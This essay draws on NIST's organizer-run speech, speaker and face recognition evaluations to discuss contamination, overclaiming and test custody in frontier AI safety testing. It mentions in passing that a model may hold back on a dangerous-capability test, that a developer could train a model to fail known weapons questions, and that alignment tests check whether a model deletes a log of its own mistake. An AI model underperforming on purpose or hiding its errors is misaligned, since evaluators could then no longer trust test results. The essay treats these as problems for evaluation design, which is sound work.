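# Lessons from organizer-run evaluation campaigns for frontier AI safety testing

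## What an organizer-run evaluation is and why the method began

In an organizer-run evaluation campaign, a body that does not itself compete tests many systems. This organizer sets the task, holds the answers, scores every entry and reports the results. The participants are the teams or companies whose systems it tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and its predecessor have run such campaigns since the late 1980s, beginning with speech recognition. NIST's speaker recognition evaluations (SRE), which test how well software can tell who is talking in a recording, have run since 1996 and are among the best documented.

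The method guards against two problems that now affect the safety testing of frontier models, the most capable current AI models.

Contamination occurs when a system or its developers are exposed to test material before the test, which inflates the score. Language models are trained on large amounts of web text. If that text includes the questions and answers of a chemistry exam, a model can do well on the exam from memory, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability in chemistry.

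Overclaiming means stating more about a system's ability or safety than the test results support. Suppose a company gives its model 40 hacking puzzles, the model solves none, and the company announces that the model cannot help anyone break into a computer network. The result shows only that the model failed those 40 puzzles with the instructions and tools it had that week.

As a remedy, speech researchers settled on separating the people who build systems from the people who evaluate them. In *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021) pair this separation with shared data, rules and metrics. They argue that an independent evaluator should report a system's performance, rather than the researchers who built it.

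### Pierce's letter and the DARPA common tasks

The original complaint was about overclaiming. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Liberman quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher.

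Along with the insults, Pierce made an argument about method. He thought the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. In his words, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He also believed that a machine able to type out whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's command of the language, which implied that engineers should stop and wait for the science.

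Pierce had already chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and Liberman judged that his letter on speech recognition did even more damage. For about a decade after 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM worked on general dictation, but most other American companies and academics either left the field or retreated to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary in one known voice. Pierce's complaint about method has held up well, but contrary to his forecast, workable speech recognition came from many small engineering gains, without the scientific foundations he wanted first.

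Jelinek's group responded by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test sets, with a metric that a computer could calculate, so that each attempt produced a number others could check. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, and adopted the idea, with whole research groups competing on a shared task. Liberman believes that DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the programme would avoid glamour and deceit. An abstract for a talk at AAAS (2011), the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, states more bluntly that the common tasks began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) maintains that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

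The first tests took place in March 1987 at two sites, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, set out the procedure in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987). The bureau picked 100 recorded sentences for systems meant to work with any voice and another 100 for systems tuned to particular speakers, and sent them out in the last week of February. It also arranged for live speakers to visit each site and read 30 sentences aloud, to imitate a demonstration. When a speaker waited for the machine to finish each sentence before reading the next, the systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour.

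Live trials on terms set by someone other than the developer were a sensible precaution, because developers can rig their own demos. NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies* repeats a joke familiar to people who assess research, "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from a rigged demo." The piece is about a later team that spent five years as independent evaluator of DARPA projects.

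The 1987 tests did not yet have all the safeguards of the mature method. Each site could score itself with its own software, and the bureau received the data for detailed analysis only after the meeting at which the sites reported. The organizer also knew that the test material in this first round was contaminated. All the test sentences came from a list of 2,200 that BBN had written and both sites possessed, and in some cases the sites had adapted their grammars (the rules for which word sequences a system should expect) to that list. Pallett recorded this openly and warned that running the same test sentences repeatedly to compare design choices "constitutes training on test material".

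The tests restored trust by replacing a habit of exaggerating progress, which Church and Hestness (2019) describe in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. Each grant proposal promised more than the last. When the money ran out, researchers declared the promised problems solved and moved on to something more ambitious, because admitting otherwise would have spoiled the next proposal. Before Church wrote a 1988 paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), people told him that the field had already solved tagging and the rest of syntax. He presented the paper anyway, with some trepidation, and the audience welcomed a modest result that could survive a credible test.

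A common test interrupts this cycle because the funder no longer depends on the grantee's word. Liberman adds that it gave newcomers a well-defined problem and the data to work on it, and produced enough evidence of gradual progress to justify decades of steady funding before the technology had much commercial success. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

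Church helped lead the return to statistical methods, and Liberman plainly admires the people who started it, so neither is a neutral source on this history. The common tests also arrived at the same time as better statistical models and faster computers, so it is hard to say how much of the later gain in accuracy came from the tests. The narrower claim that the tests made the field fundable again seems better supported, because it concerns what sceptical officials would accept, and both men give the same account of that.

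### One cycle: the 2006 speaker recognition evaluation

Speaker recognition had a similar problem. Alvin Martin, who coordinated NIST's speaker evaluations for many years, recalled in a 2012 talk that presenters at a 1994 workshop in Martigny, Switzerland, had used so many different datasets and performance measures that meaningful comparison was very difficult. After smaller rounds in 1992 and 1995, NIST began its regular series of evaluations in 1996.

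The evaluation started with a plan dated 8 March, in which NIST (2006) fixed the task, rules, metric, file formats and main dates before the test data went out. The task was speaker detection. A system receives some speech from a known person, the target speaker, and must decide whether that person is talking in a separate recording. Each pairing of a target speaker with a recording is one trial.

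NIST offered 15 test conditions, which differed in how much speech the system had to learn from and what kind of recording it had to judge. Some used about ten seconds of speech and others whole conversations. Some mixed both callers' voices into one channel, and some used a recording from a separate microphone instead of the telephone signal. Every participant had to do the core test, in which the system learned from one telephone conversation and judged another. The other 14 conditions were optional, so teams could follow their own interests and still be compared on the core test.

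Teams had until 27 March to sign up, and each site was due to receive a hard drive on 24 April with the recordings and the lists of trials but no answers. Data released without answers is called blind data. Sequestered data is stricter because it never leaves the organizer's custody, so participants do not see even the questions. Because participants had the recordings, NIST had to protect the test with rules. Nobody could listen to the recordings before submitting all results. Each decision could draw only on the recording and the target speaker in that trial, never on the rest of the test set, except in an optional mode that let systems update themselves as they went. NIST reasoned that a system ready for use must cope with whatever recording arrives, without the artificial advantage of having seen the others.

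The participants then had 20 days. For every trial, a system had to decide, true or false, whether the target was speaking, and give a score expressing its confidence that the target was. The miss rate is the share of trials with the target speaking that a system fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of trials without the target speaking that it wrongly flags. NIST combined the two rates into a weighted sum, called the detection cost. NIST required a decision as well as a score because choosing the threshold, the score above which to answer "true", is part of the task and a hard research problem in itself.

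Two routine rules did much to prevent overclaiming. A submission had to cover every trial in a test, up to 75,000 of them, so a team could not leave out recordings that its system handled badly. Przybocki, Martin and Le (2007), in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations Utilizing the Mixer Corpora*, point out that this included trials in languages other than English. A team could enter up to three systems in a test, but it had to name one as its primary system beforehand, so it could not wait for the results and then present whichever system happened to score best as its primary one.

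Submissions closed just before midnight on 14 May, Washington time. NIST scored them all against the same answer key and planned to return the first results on 22 May. It also promised to send teams the key shortly after the deadline so that they could score as many further variants as they liked. Those extra scores were useful for research, but the official ones came from answers that the teams had submitted before seeing the key.

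The cycle ended with a workshop in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 25 to 27 June. Each participant had to send at least one person to give a meaningful account of its system, and a team that didn't risked exclusion from later rounds. The workshops admitted only participants and interested government organizations, according to Martin, and NIST limited what participants could publish about one another. A table of scores shows only that one system beat another. The explanations also gave other teams something to build on, which Pierce had found missing in 1969.

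Przybocki and colleagues counted 36 participating sites in 2006, up from 24 in each of the two previous years. The sites entered 96 systems and produced 283 sets of results across the 15 conditions. Only six of the sites were in the United States. A site could be a team of several organizations. *Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission* (Brümmer, Burget and colleagues, 2007) describes the entry of a consortium with four partners from South Africa, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic.

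### How frontier AI safety tests run today

Safety tests of frontier models come in two main kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of models that anyone can download with those of closed commercial models, and found that the leading downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act as its developers and users intend. For instance, a model may be able to delete the log that records its own mistake, and the evaluator tests whether it does.

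Most often, the model's developer runs the tests. It chooses the tasks, scores the answers, interprets the scores and decides what to publish, so the participant does all of the organizer's jobs.

A developer can also invite an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR. The evaluator brings its own tasks and judgement, which makes the evaluation more independent. But the developer still decides which model the evaluator sees, for how long and with how much inside information.

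A government institute comes closer to NIST's position. Britain's institute has tested models before their release since its founding in November 2023, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two firms would not give the institute their new models to test. Participation in the SRE was also voluntary, but a speech laboratory that stayed away missed a useful comparison, whereas a frontier developer that stays away may release a model to the public without the independent test.

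A test just before release also comes too late for risks that emerge during development, and the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge that early.

The deeper difference is that the SRE's results were meant to show whether a system did a known task well. The organizer knew the right answer to every trial, so a low error rate was direct evidence of skill at that task under those conditions. *SRE12 Results*, NIST's page for the 2012 round, warns readers not to treat the scores as a sign of how well the systems would perform in applications. It adds that NIST checked only the output participants submitted, not the systems themselves.

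A developer uses a safety test to support a stronger claim, that something harmful cannot or will not happen in situations nobody has tried. Poor performance on a test of bioweapons knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, but it may also mean that the testers gave poor instructions or too little time, or that the model held back. The incentives also differ. Speech teams worked for months to get the best score they could, so NIST could treat the result as their best effort. A company that hopes to release its model has much less reason to push for the highest score on a test of how much harm the model can do.

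## How the campaigns kept test data unseen

NIST has kept test data unseen in two ways. In its speaker recognition evaluations, it sends participants the recordings without the answers and scores what they return. In its face recognition tests, it withholds the photographs and runs the participants' software on them itself. Sending the data out is much less work for the organizer, but it relies on participants following rules, which nobody can fully check, and the organizer needs fresh data for the next round.

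### Blind data in the speaker evaluations

For the 2010 round, as in 2006, NIST sent participants the recordings on a hard drive (NIST, 2010). The teams had all the test questions, while NIST held the answer key and never handled the systems.

This cost NIST little because the participants supplied the large amount of computing required. Each test in 2010 could contain up to 750,000 trials. In 2012, the required test had about 1.4 million trials and an optional one had 67 million, according to *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (Gonzalez-Rodriguez, 2014), a history of the series by a researcher whose laboratory took part. A company could also enter without showing anyone its software.

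A team that holds the test questions could answer them by hand, so NIST banned participants from listening to the recordings or using transcripts made by people. The 2024 round included video, so NIST (2024) also banned them from watching the clips or marking by hand where a face appears.

The rule that systems must decide each trial separately prevents them from using the other test recordings to inform a decision. Suppose a system finds a moderate resemblance between a target speaker and a recording, which is hard to interpret on its own. If the system could also compare the target with the thousands of other recordings in the test, it might find that hardly any of them come closer, and answer "true" with much more confidence. A bank checking one caller's voice has no such set of recordings. In 2010 NIST therefore ruled out adjusting scores across test recordings or across target speakers.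 It also ruled out using the test recordings as examples of what impostors sound like, although teams could use speech from earlier rounds for that.

In 2012 NIST offered a small side test, of either 20 or 200 trials, for systems that included human listeners. People can't forget the recordings they have just heard, so NIST (2012) planned to release each trial only after the participant had submitted an answer to the previous one. This would keep participants from revising an early answer after hearing a later recording.

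NIST had little means of checking whether teams followed the rules. If someone listened to the hardest recordings and corrected the system's answers, the submitted file would look like any other. NIST's main safeguards were the compulsory workshop talk and the threat of exclusion. Under the 2024 rules, a site that breaks them cannot register again until it commits to full compliance. These safeguards are probably enough in a research community whose members meet every year or two, but they would be a weaker deterrent for a company whose product launch depended on the score.

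### Sequestered data in the face recognition tests

Developers can have NIST test their face recognition software for free. A developer first signs a participation agreement, then adapts its software to a published interface, a fixed set of commands that NIST's test program uses to operate it. According to *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), the developer next runs the software through a validation package, which also bundles it for submission, then encrypts the bundle and gives NIST a link to download it.

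The bundle must contain everything NIST needs to run the test, including executable code, configuration files and the validation results. For a related test on morphed photographs, NIST accepts only submissions signed with the cryptographic key the developer registered on its agreement, so a third party cannot enter software in the developer's name.

NIST then runs the software on images that the developer never sees, and it doesn't need the source code to do so. For a 2017 face recognition challenge run with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, developers sent in software compiled into machine code, as Biometric Update reported in *IARPA, NIST hosting face recognition challenge to improve accuracy*. TrojAI, a campaign to detect hidden behaviour in AI models, also uses software submission.

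A developer that never receives the test data cannot look at the questions or correct an answer by hand. It has no copy to train on afterwards, so NIST can use the same images for the next developer. Sequestration also lets an organizer test on material it could not hand out. For example, NIST's fingerprint test uses data that the US Privacy Act protects. Participants never have access to this data, so they prepare with similar public data.

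NIST has to provide the hardware, get every developer's code to run on it and process submissions in order of arrival, so it has limited how often developers can submit. An older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* allowed each developer one submission every four months. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the main test of whether two photographs show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

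The developer has to trust NIST with a working copy of its product, although newer technical arrangements aim to hide the model from the tester as well as the data from the developer. The developer also learns less from its mistakes, because it can't look at the photographs that its face recognition software got wrong. Speaker recognition teams could go back to the recordings with the answer key and find out why their systems had failed.

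NIST has also planned to test speaker recognition this way. *SRSE Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024) announced an invitation-only pilot in which participants would submit their software, with everything needed to run it, to run on machines cut off from any network. NIST and the participants would first run the software on the same validation data to confirm that it gave the same output on NIST's machines. When NIST last updated the announcement, in February 2024, it had not yet released the validation data. In its regular evaluation that autumn, NIST still sent the test data to participants.

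### How returned scores reveal the answers

Participants learn something about the hidden answers whenever the organizer returns a score, no matter how well it guards the data. On a test of ten true-or-false questions, for example, a team might submit ten guesses and learn that six are right. If it changes only its first answer and resubmits, the score will rise to seven if the new answer is right and fall to five if the old one was. By repeating this for the other questions, the team can learn every answer in at most eleven submissions without understanding the questions.

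Changing one answer at a time would be slow on a large test, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack. The attacker submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a test with 4,000 hidden answers, 400 sheets are enough to raise the apparent accuracy to about 57%, even though every sheet was filled in at random. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers.

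Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. They copied the scoring method of Kaggle, a machine learning competition host that reports scores to five decimal places. The public score improved steadily with more submissions, but the final answers did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

Under their remedy, the Ladder, the organizer sets a step size and shows a new score only if a submission beats the participant's best displayed score by more than that step. Otherwise the organizer shows the old score again. In the example below, the scores are error rates, so lower is better, and the step is one percentage point.

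| Submission | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 28% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 28% |

A participant using an ordinary leaderboard might learn that its second submission scored slightly better than its first and that its third scored slightly worse. These small differences may be luck, but an attacker can collect them. Under the Ladder, the participant learns only that neither the second nor the third submission was a clear improvement. The trick of changing one answer at a time also fails, because one answer on a 4,000-question test moves the score by only 0.025 percentage points.

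If the Ladder updates a participant's displayed error rate only when it improves by at least one percentage point, the rate can change only about a hundred times. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, however often the participant submits. The proof shows that, with a large enough test, it is unlikely that any of them leads to a badly misleading score. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can multiply the error in the scores tenfold on an ordinary leaderboard, while Blum and Hardt's worst-case bound on that error for the Ladder rises by only about a quarter.

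A step chosen in advance may suit the first week of a competition but be too coarse for the last, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically, by testing whether each improvement is larger than chance would explain. Under the random-answer attack, this version's scores stayed within the range that luck alone would produce.

The Ladder is weaker when one participant secretly holds several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the hidden data needed to keep scores accurate then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the Ladder's rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each team, which works even if teams cheat this way. Fake accounts are a smaller worry for an organizer like NIST, which signs an agreement with every participant, than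 for an open website.

This kind of leak was rare in the traditional speaker evaluations because teams saw no official scores until submissions had closed. It became a serious problem only when NIST began offering scores during competitions.

### Progress and final subsets

A simpler defence is to divide the hidden data. Participants get live scores on one part, and the final ranking depends on the rest. Kaggle does this with its public and private leaderboards, and NIST adopted it for a special challenge in 2013–14.

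NIST wanted to attract researchers from outside the speech field without making them process hundreds of hours of audio first. It therefore sent out i-vectors instead of audio, each a list of typically a few hundred numbers that summarise the voice and the recording conditions. With no audio to hear, teams no longer needed a rule against listening. According to Gonzalez-Rodriguez, an online system scored each submission in real time on 40% of the test data, and every team could see the others' best results. The other 60% was not used for this feedback.

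NIST used the same design for two challenges on telephone speech, described in *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022). The 2019 challenge had a progress part and a test part, and drew 1,347 submissions from 67 organizations. For the next challenge, which opened in August 2020, NIST assigned about 30% of the target speakers to the progress part and 70% to the test part. Participants had to submit scores for all trials without knowing which part each trial belonged to, so they couldn't treat the two parts differently.

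Each team could submit three times a day, and by December 2021 the 33 teams had made more than 4,400 valid submissions. Their results were slightly better on the test part than on the progress part, whereas overfitting to the progress part, meaning adjustment to its quirks, should have made them worse. Sadjadi and colleagues suspect that the test part was easier, because it included languages with fewer than ten speakers each, and every trial compared voices in the same language. An easier test part could have masked some overfitting, so the better results are only weak evidence that there was none. NIST also occasionally published updated rankings on the test part while the challenge was open, so the teams had some feedback on that part too.

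The leak may also have been small because teams got very little feedback per hidden answer. The progress part contained about 417,000 trials, and the average team submitted about 130 times over 16 months, compared with 400 submissions on 4,000 answers in the example above.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that honest participants do much less damage than an attacker could. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public part of the test data than on the private part, though chance could explain the difference. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and again found little sign of substantial overfitting.

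Researchers had compared systems for years on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems that had done best on the old images generally also did best on the new ones, often by a wider margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that small changes in how people collected and selected the data had lowered accuracy more than a decade of repeated testing had.

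One explanation for such results, from Blum and Hardt, is that many researchers use the test set only to check whether their latest system is clearly better than their previous best. In effect, they apply the Ladder to themselves. Kaggle contestants also have a reason to avoid overfitting to the public part of the test set, because the prize depends on the private part. A developer that publishes its score on a test set with no private part would not have that incentive, so the reassuring findings may not apply to it.

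### Reuse across rounds and the cost of new data

Dividing the data protects a test during one competition, but the organizers of the speaker evaluations also had to deal with what participants remembered from earlier ones. After each round, the test data became development material for the next. By 2010, a new participant could have all the evaluation data from 1996 to 2008. General release can take much longer. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which collects and distributes speech data, released the *2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Test Set* only in July 2026.

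Most of the 2010 speakers were new, but NIST also re-recorded some people from earlier rounds, which let it study how the time between recordings affects accuracy. Teams might already have had recordings of these returning speakers. NIST allowed them to use the old speech for general development and as examples of impostors, but not to build their models of the 2010 target speakers. Even if every team followed this rule, a system trained on the old rounds could still have learned something about a returning speaker's voice.

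In 2012 NIST made this familiarity part of the test. It took most of the target speakers from earlier rounds, up to 2,250 in all, and gave participants all the old recordings of them at registration. Systems could also use data on every target speaker when judging a trial, which NIST had previously forbidden. To find out how much this helped, NIST included both impostors who were new to everyone and impostors whose speech was already in the systems' data. This approach is sensible when an organizer can't prevent exposure but knows which items participants have seen.

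For the 2020 telephone challenge, NIST saved resources by using unreleased parts of old collections. One collection consisted of calls that paid volunteers made to friends and family, and NIST used the voices of the people who answered. Nobody had labelled these voices, so the organizers started from the phone numbers and worked out who was speaking with speaker recognition software and a great deal of listening. Unreleased recordings from a familiar collection have much in common with the released ones, including the language and the telephone equipment. NIST therefore kept the source secret until December 2021 so that teams could not tune their systems to it.

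Collecting completely new data is expensive because hundreds of people have to take part. Przybocki and colleagues describe how, for the evaluations of 2004 to 2006, an automated system phoned registered volunteers, paired them up and gave them a topic to discuss. NIST wanted at least eight conversations from each target speaker on one telephone, plus others on different telephones, and the volunteers' pay included incentives to complete them. For languages other than English, the collectors set aside special calling days and offered bonuses. Przybocki and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the need for more data and the cost of collecting it remained "an issue of concern". NIST held no evaluation that year, partly to allow more time for collection, and afterwards moved from annual evaluations to one every two years.

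New recordings also make it harder to measure progress, since a better score may only mean that the new voices were easier to tell apart. To check for this, NIST asked teams to keep an old system unchanged and run it on the new data. One site's 2005 system did about equally well on the 2005 and 2006 recordings, while its new system did considerably better on the 2006 ones. Przybocki and colleagues concluded that the two tests were about equally hard and that the improvement was real.

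## Contamination in frontier model tests and what hidden data would fix

A speech team had to break NIST's rules to train on the test recordings, but a language model developer can train on a test unintentionally once it is on the public web. Outsiders can't search the developer's training data to check. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that it is often unknown whether a closed model was trained on a given test.

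### How test material reaches a model

Test material reaches models in four main ways: the model trains on the test items, it trains on near copies of them, developers who know the test tune the model, or prompts are captured while an evaluator runs the test.

Researchers often post a test's questions and answers in an online repository, where web crawlers collect them. An organizer can prevent this by never publishing them.

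Near copies of test questions are harder to catch because filters that look for matching strings of words miss them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which keep a problem's structure but change its wording. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions. Keeping the questions hidden also prevents write-ups, because people can't explain problems they haven't seen. But it does not help if the test writer drew on public sources. If a biologist bases secret questions on published case reports, a model trained on those reports can recall the answers without having seen the questions.

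Developers can also tune towards a test they know. The crudest way is to train on its items. They can also publish only their best result. One company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top scorer. NIST prevents this kind of selection by requiring each team to name its primary system beforehand. Hidden data alone does not prevent it, though it does stop developers from training on the exact questions. Anyone who knows the format can still train on thousands of similar ones. Angulo and colleagues point to models that score highly on newly written arithmetic problems but often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing a set of such changes in advance and reporting scores on both the original and the altered items.

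The last route to contamination is the test itself. A proprietary model normally runs on its developer's servers, and the evaluator sends it prompts through an API. The developer therefore receives every prompt in plain text, even if the test was never on the web. In effect, sequestered data becomes blind data. NIST could tolerate blind data because it collected new recordings for each round of its speaker evaluations, but a safety evaluator usually wants to reuse the same prompts on next year's model.

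Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set prevents only one of the five types of contamination they distinguish. That is still useful, because this type includes both exact test items and reworded copies. Another type, in which a model finds the answers during the test, is a separate problem. When they had 41 evaluation documents checked against the list, none dealt with all five types, although the two reviewers often disagreed about how to apply it.

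How much contamination matters for safety depends on the test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model that has memorized the answers looks more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the cautious side. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, contamination can make the model look safer than it is, because a developer that has seen the requests can train the model to refuse those and leave it willing to answer similar ones. A developer could also train a model to fail known questions about weapons. Keeping test data hidden therefore matters most when contamination would produce a result that benefits the developer.

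### Evidence from coding, cyber and biology tests

The most detailed account concerns a coding test, SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes its own fix, and the evaluator runs tests the model hasn't seen. The original fixes are public. OpenAI created this version of the test in 2024, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

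OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web software used in the task, had probably added the setting in version 4.1 or 4.2.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to get details from each model. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. All three models reproduced parts of some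 tasks or their repairs. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced the repair with the correct line numbers.

This is convincing evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised scores. OpenAI published examples but not a count of the affected tasks. It also reported that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, partly because they knew details missing from the description. Memory especially helps on a badly written test, where a model may have no other way to learn what the grader requires.

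The cleanest way to measure the effect would be to compare public and private versions of one test, matched for difficulty. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, made a less controlled comparison in April 2026, when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on the tests CAISI had selected in advance, it performed like one released eight months earlier. CAISI's selection included two held-out tests, one of them PortBench, in which models translate software tools from one programming language into another.

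| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (from an existing cybersecurity platform) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

The two tests differ in much more than secrecy, so DeepSeek's drop from 74% to 44% is not a measure of contamination. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped just as far. DeepSeek was also far behind on the cybersecurity test, which CAISI did not class as held out. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that SWE-bench Verified no longer distinguishes strong models from average ones.

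Cyber tests are unusually prone to contamination. *MiST* (2026), which describes a model trained for security work, warns that these tests often draw on the same public material as the training data. Many reuse problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string, the "flag". Players publish explanations of their solutions afterwards.

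*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoided this by entering AI agents in five live contests in 2025, before anyone could publish solutions. All the agents shared one team account, and an intermediary program forwarded only the first correct answer to each problem, so that the experiment would not distort the rankings. Across three models and two agent designs, the success rate was 6.3% in the live contests, compared with 14.4% on 180 problems from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

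The live contests may have been harder. To compare results on identical problems, Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about the old problems and rely on their own reasoning. Across 360 results, 180 from each model, the number solved fell from 49 to 35. But the instruction can't make a model forget the problems, and it may also have led the models to use less of their ordinary security knowledge. The models, such as GPT-4.1, are also old by now.

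*AICrypto* (2025), by contrast, found no sign that published solutions raised scores. Of its 150 cryptography contest problems, 85 had official solutions online, and models tended to do worse on these than on the other 65. Organizers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard problems, which would mask some benefit from memorization. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that every published solution raises the score.

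Less data has been published for biology. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, regularly compares models' results on tasks it has shared with those on tasks it has kept private. This is the right comparison, but SecureBio gives no figures in its statement of principles and practices.

### How evaluators keep tests private now

SecureBio shows its holdout tasks to no outside organization and plants canary strings in its tests, unique sequences of characters that make leaked copies easy to find. For its other private tasks, it withholds the solutions and scoring information from developers and forbids them to train on any part of the tests. It reports only overall statistics, so a developer cannot work out which tasks its model failed and train for those. This also limits how much returned scores reveal about the test, a problem in online competitions. But if SecureBio runs a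 holdout task through a developer's API, the prompt still passes through that developer's servers.

The arrangements for FrontierMath, a test of very hard original mathematics problems, caused a public dispute. The research group Epoch AI sets out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owns them. It can see all the problems, and the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the full set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

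Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch needed OpenAI's consent to disclose the funding and received it only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not explain who could see the answers. In a reply on the discussion page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the material and said that the two had "a verbal agreement" not to use it in training. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's reported score but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the holdout set, The Decoder reported.

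OpenAI may well have kept its word, but outsiders could not check, and organizer-run campaigns exist so that nobody has to rely on a participant's word. Access to the answers can also help a developer that never trains on them, for instance by showing which kinds of problem to train its next model on. The 50-problem holdout set reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because OpenAI has the questions and employs people who could solve some of them.

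MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps a stricter reserve of prompts for AILuminate, its test of how models respond to hazardous requests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model had processed the reserve prompts before 2026. The prompts cover subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers wrote them under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them broadly even with the working groups that defined the hazards.

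Private tests have also spread to general rankings. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a widely used score of overall ability, combines nine tests. In its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company marks five of them as private, and those five carry 60% of the weight. But "private" has no fixed meaning. It can describe a test that a developer partly owns, one that has passed through several companies' servers, or one held in reserve and never run on any model.

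### The conflict over custody

NIST tests face recognition by running the developer's software itself. The same solution works for a language model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself on cloud processors, so it did not have to send its PortBench tasks to DeepSeek.

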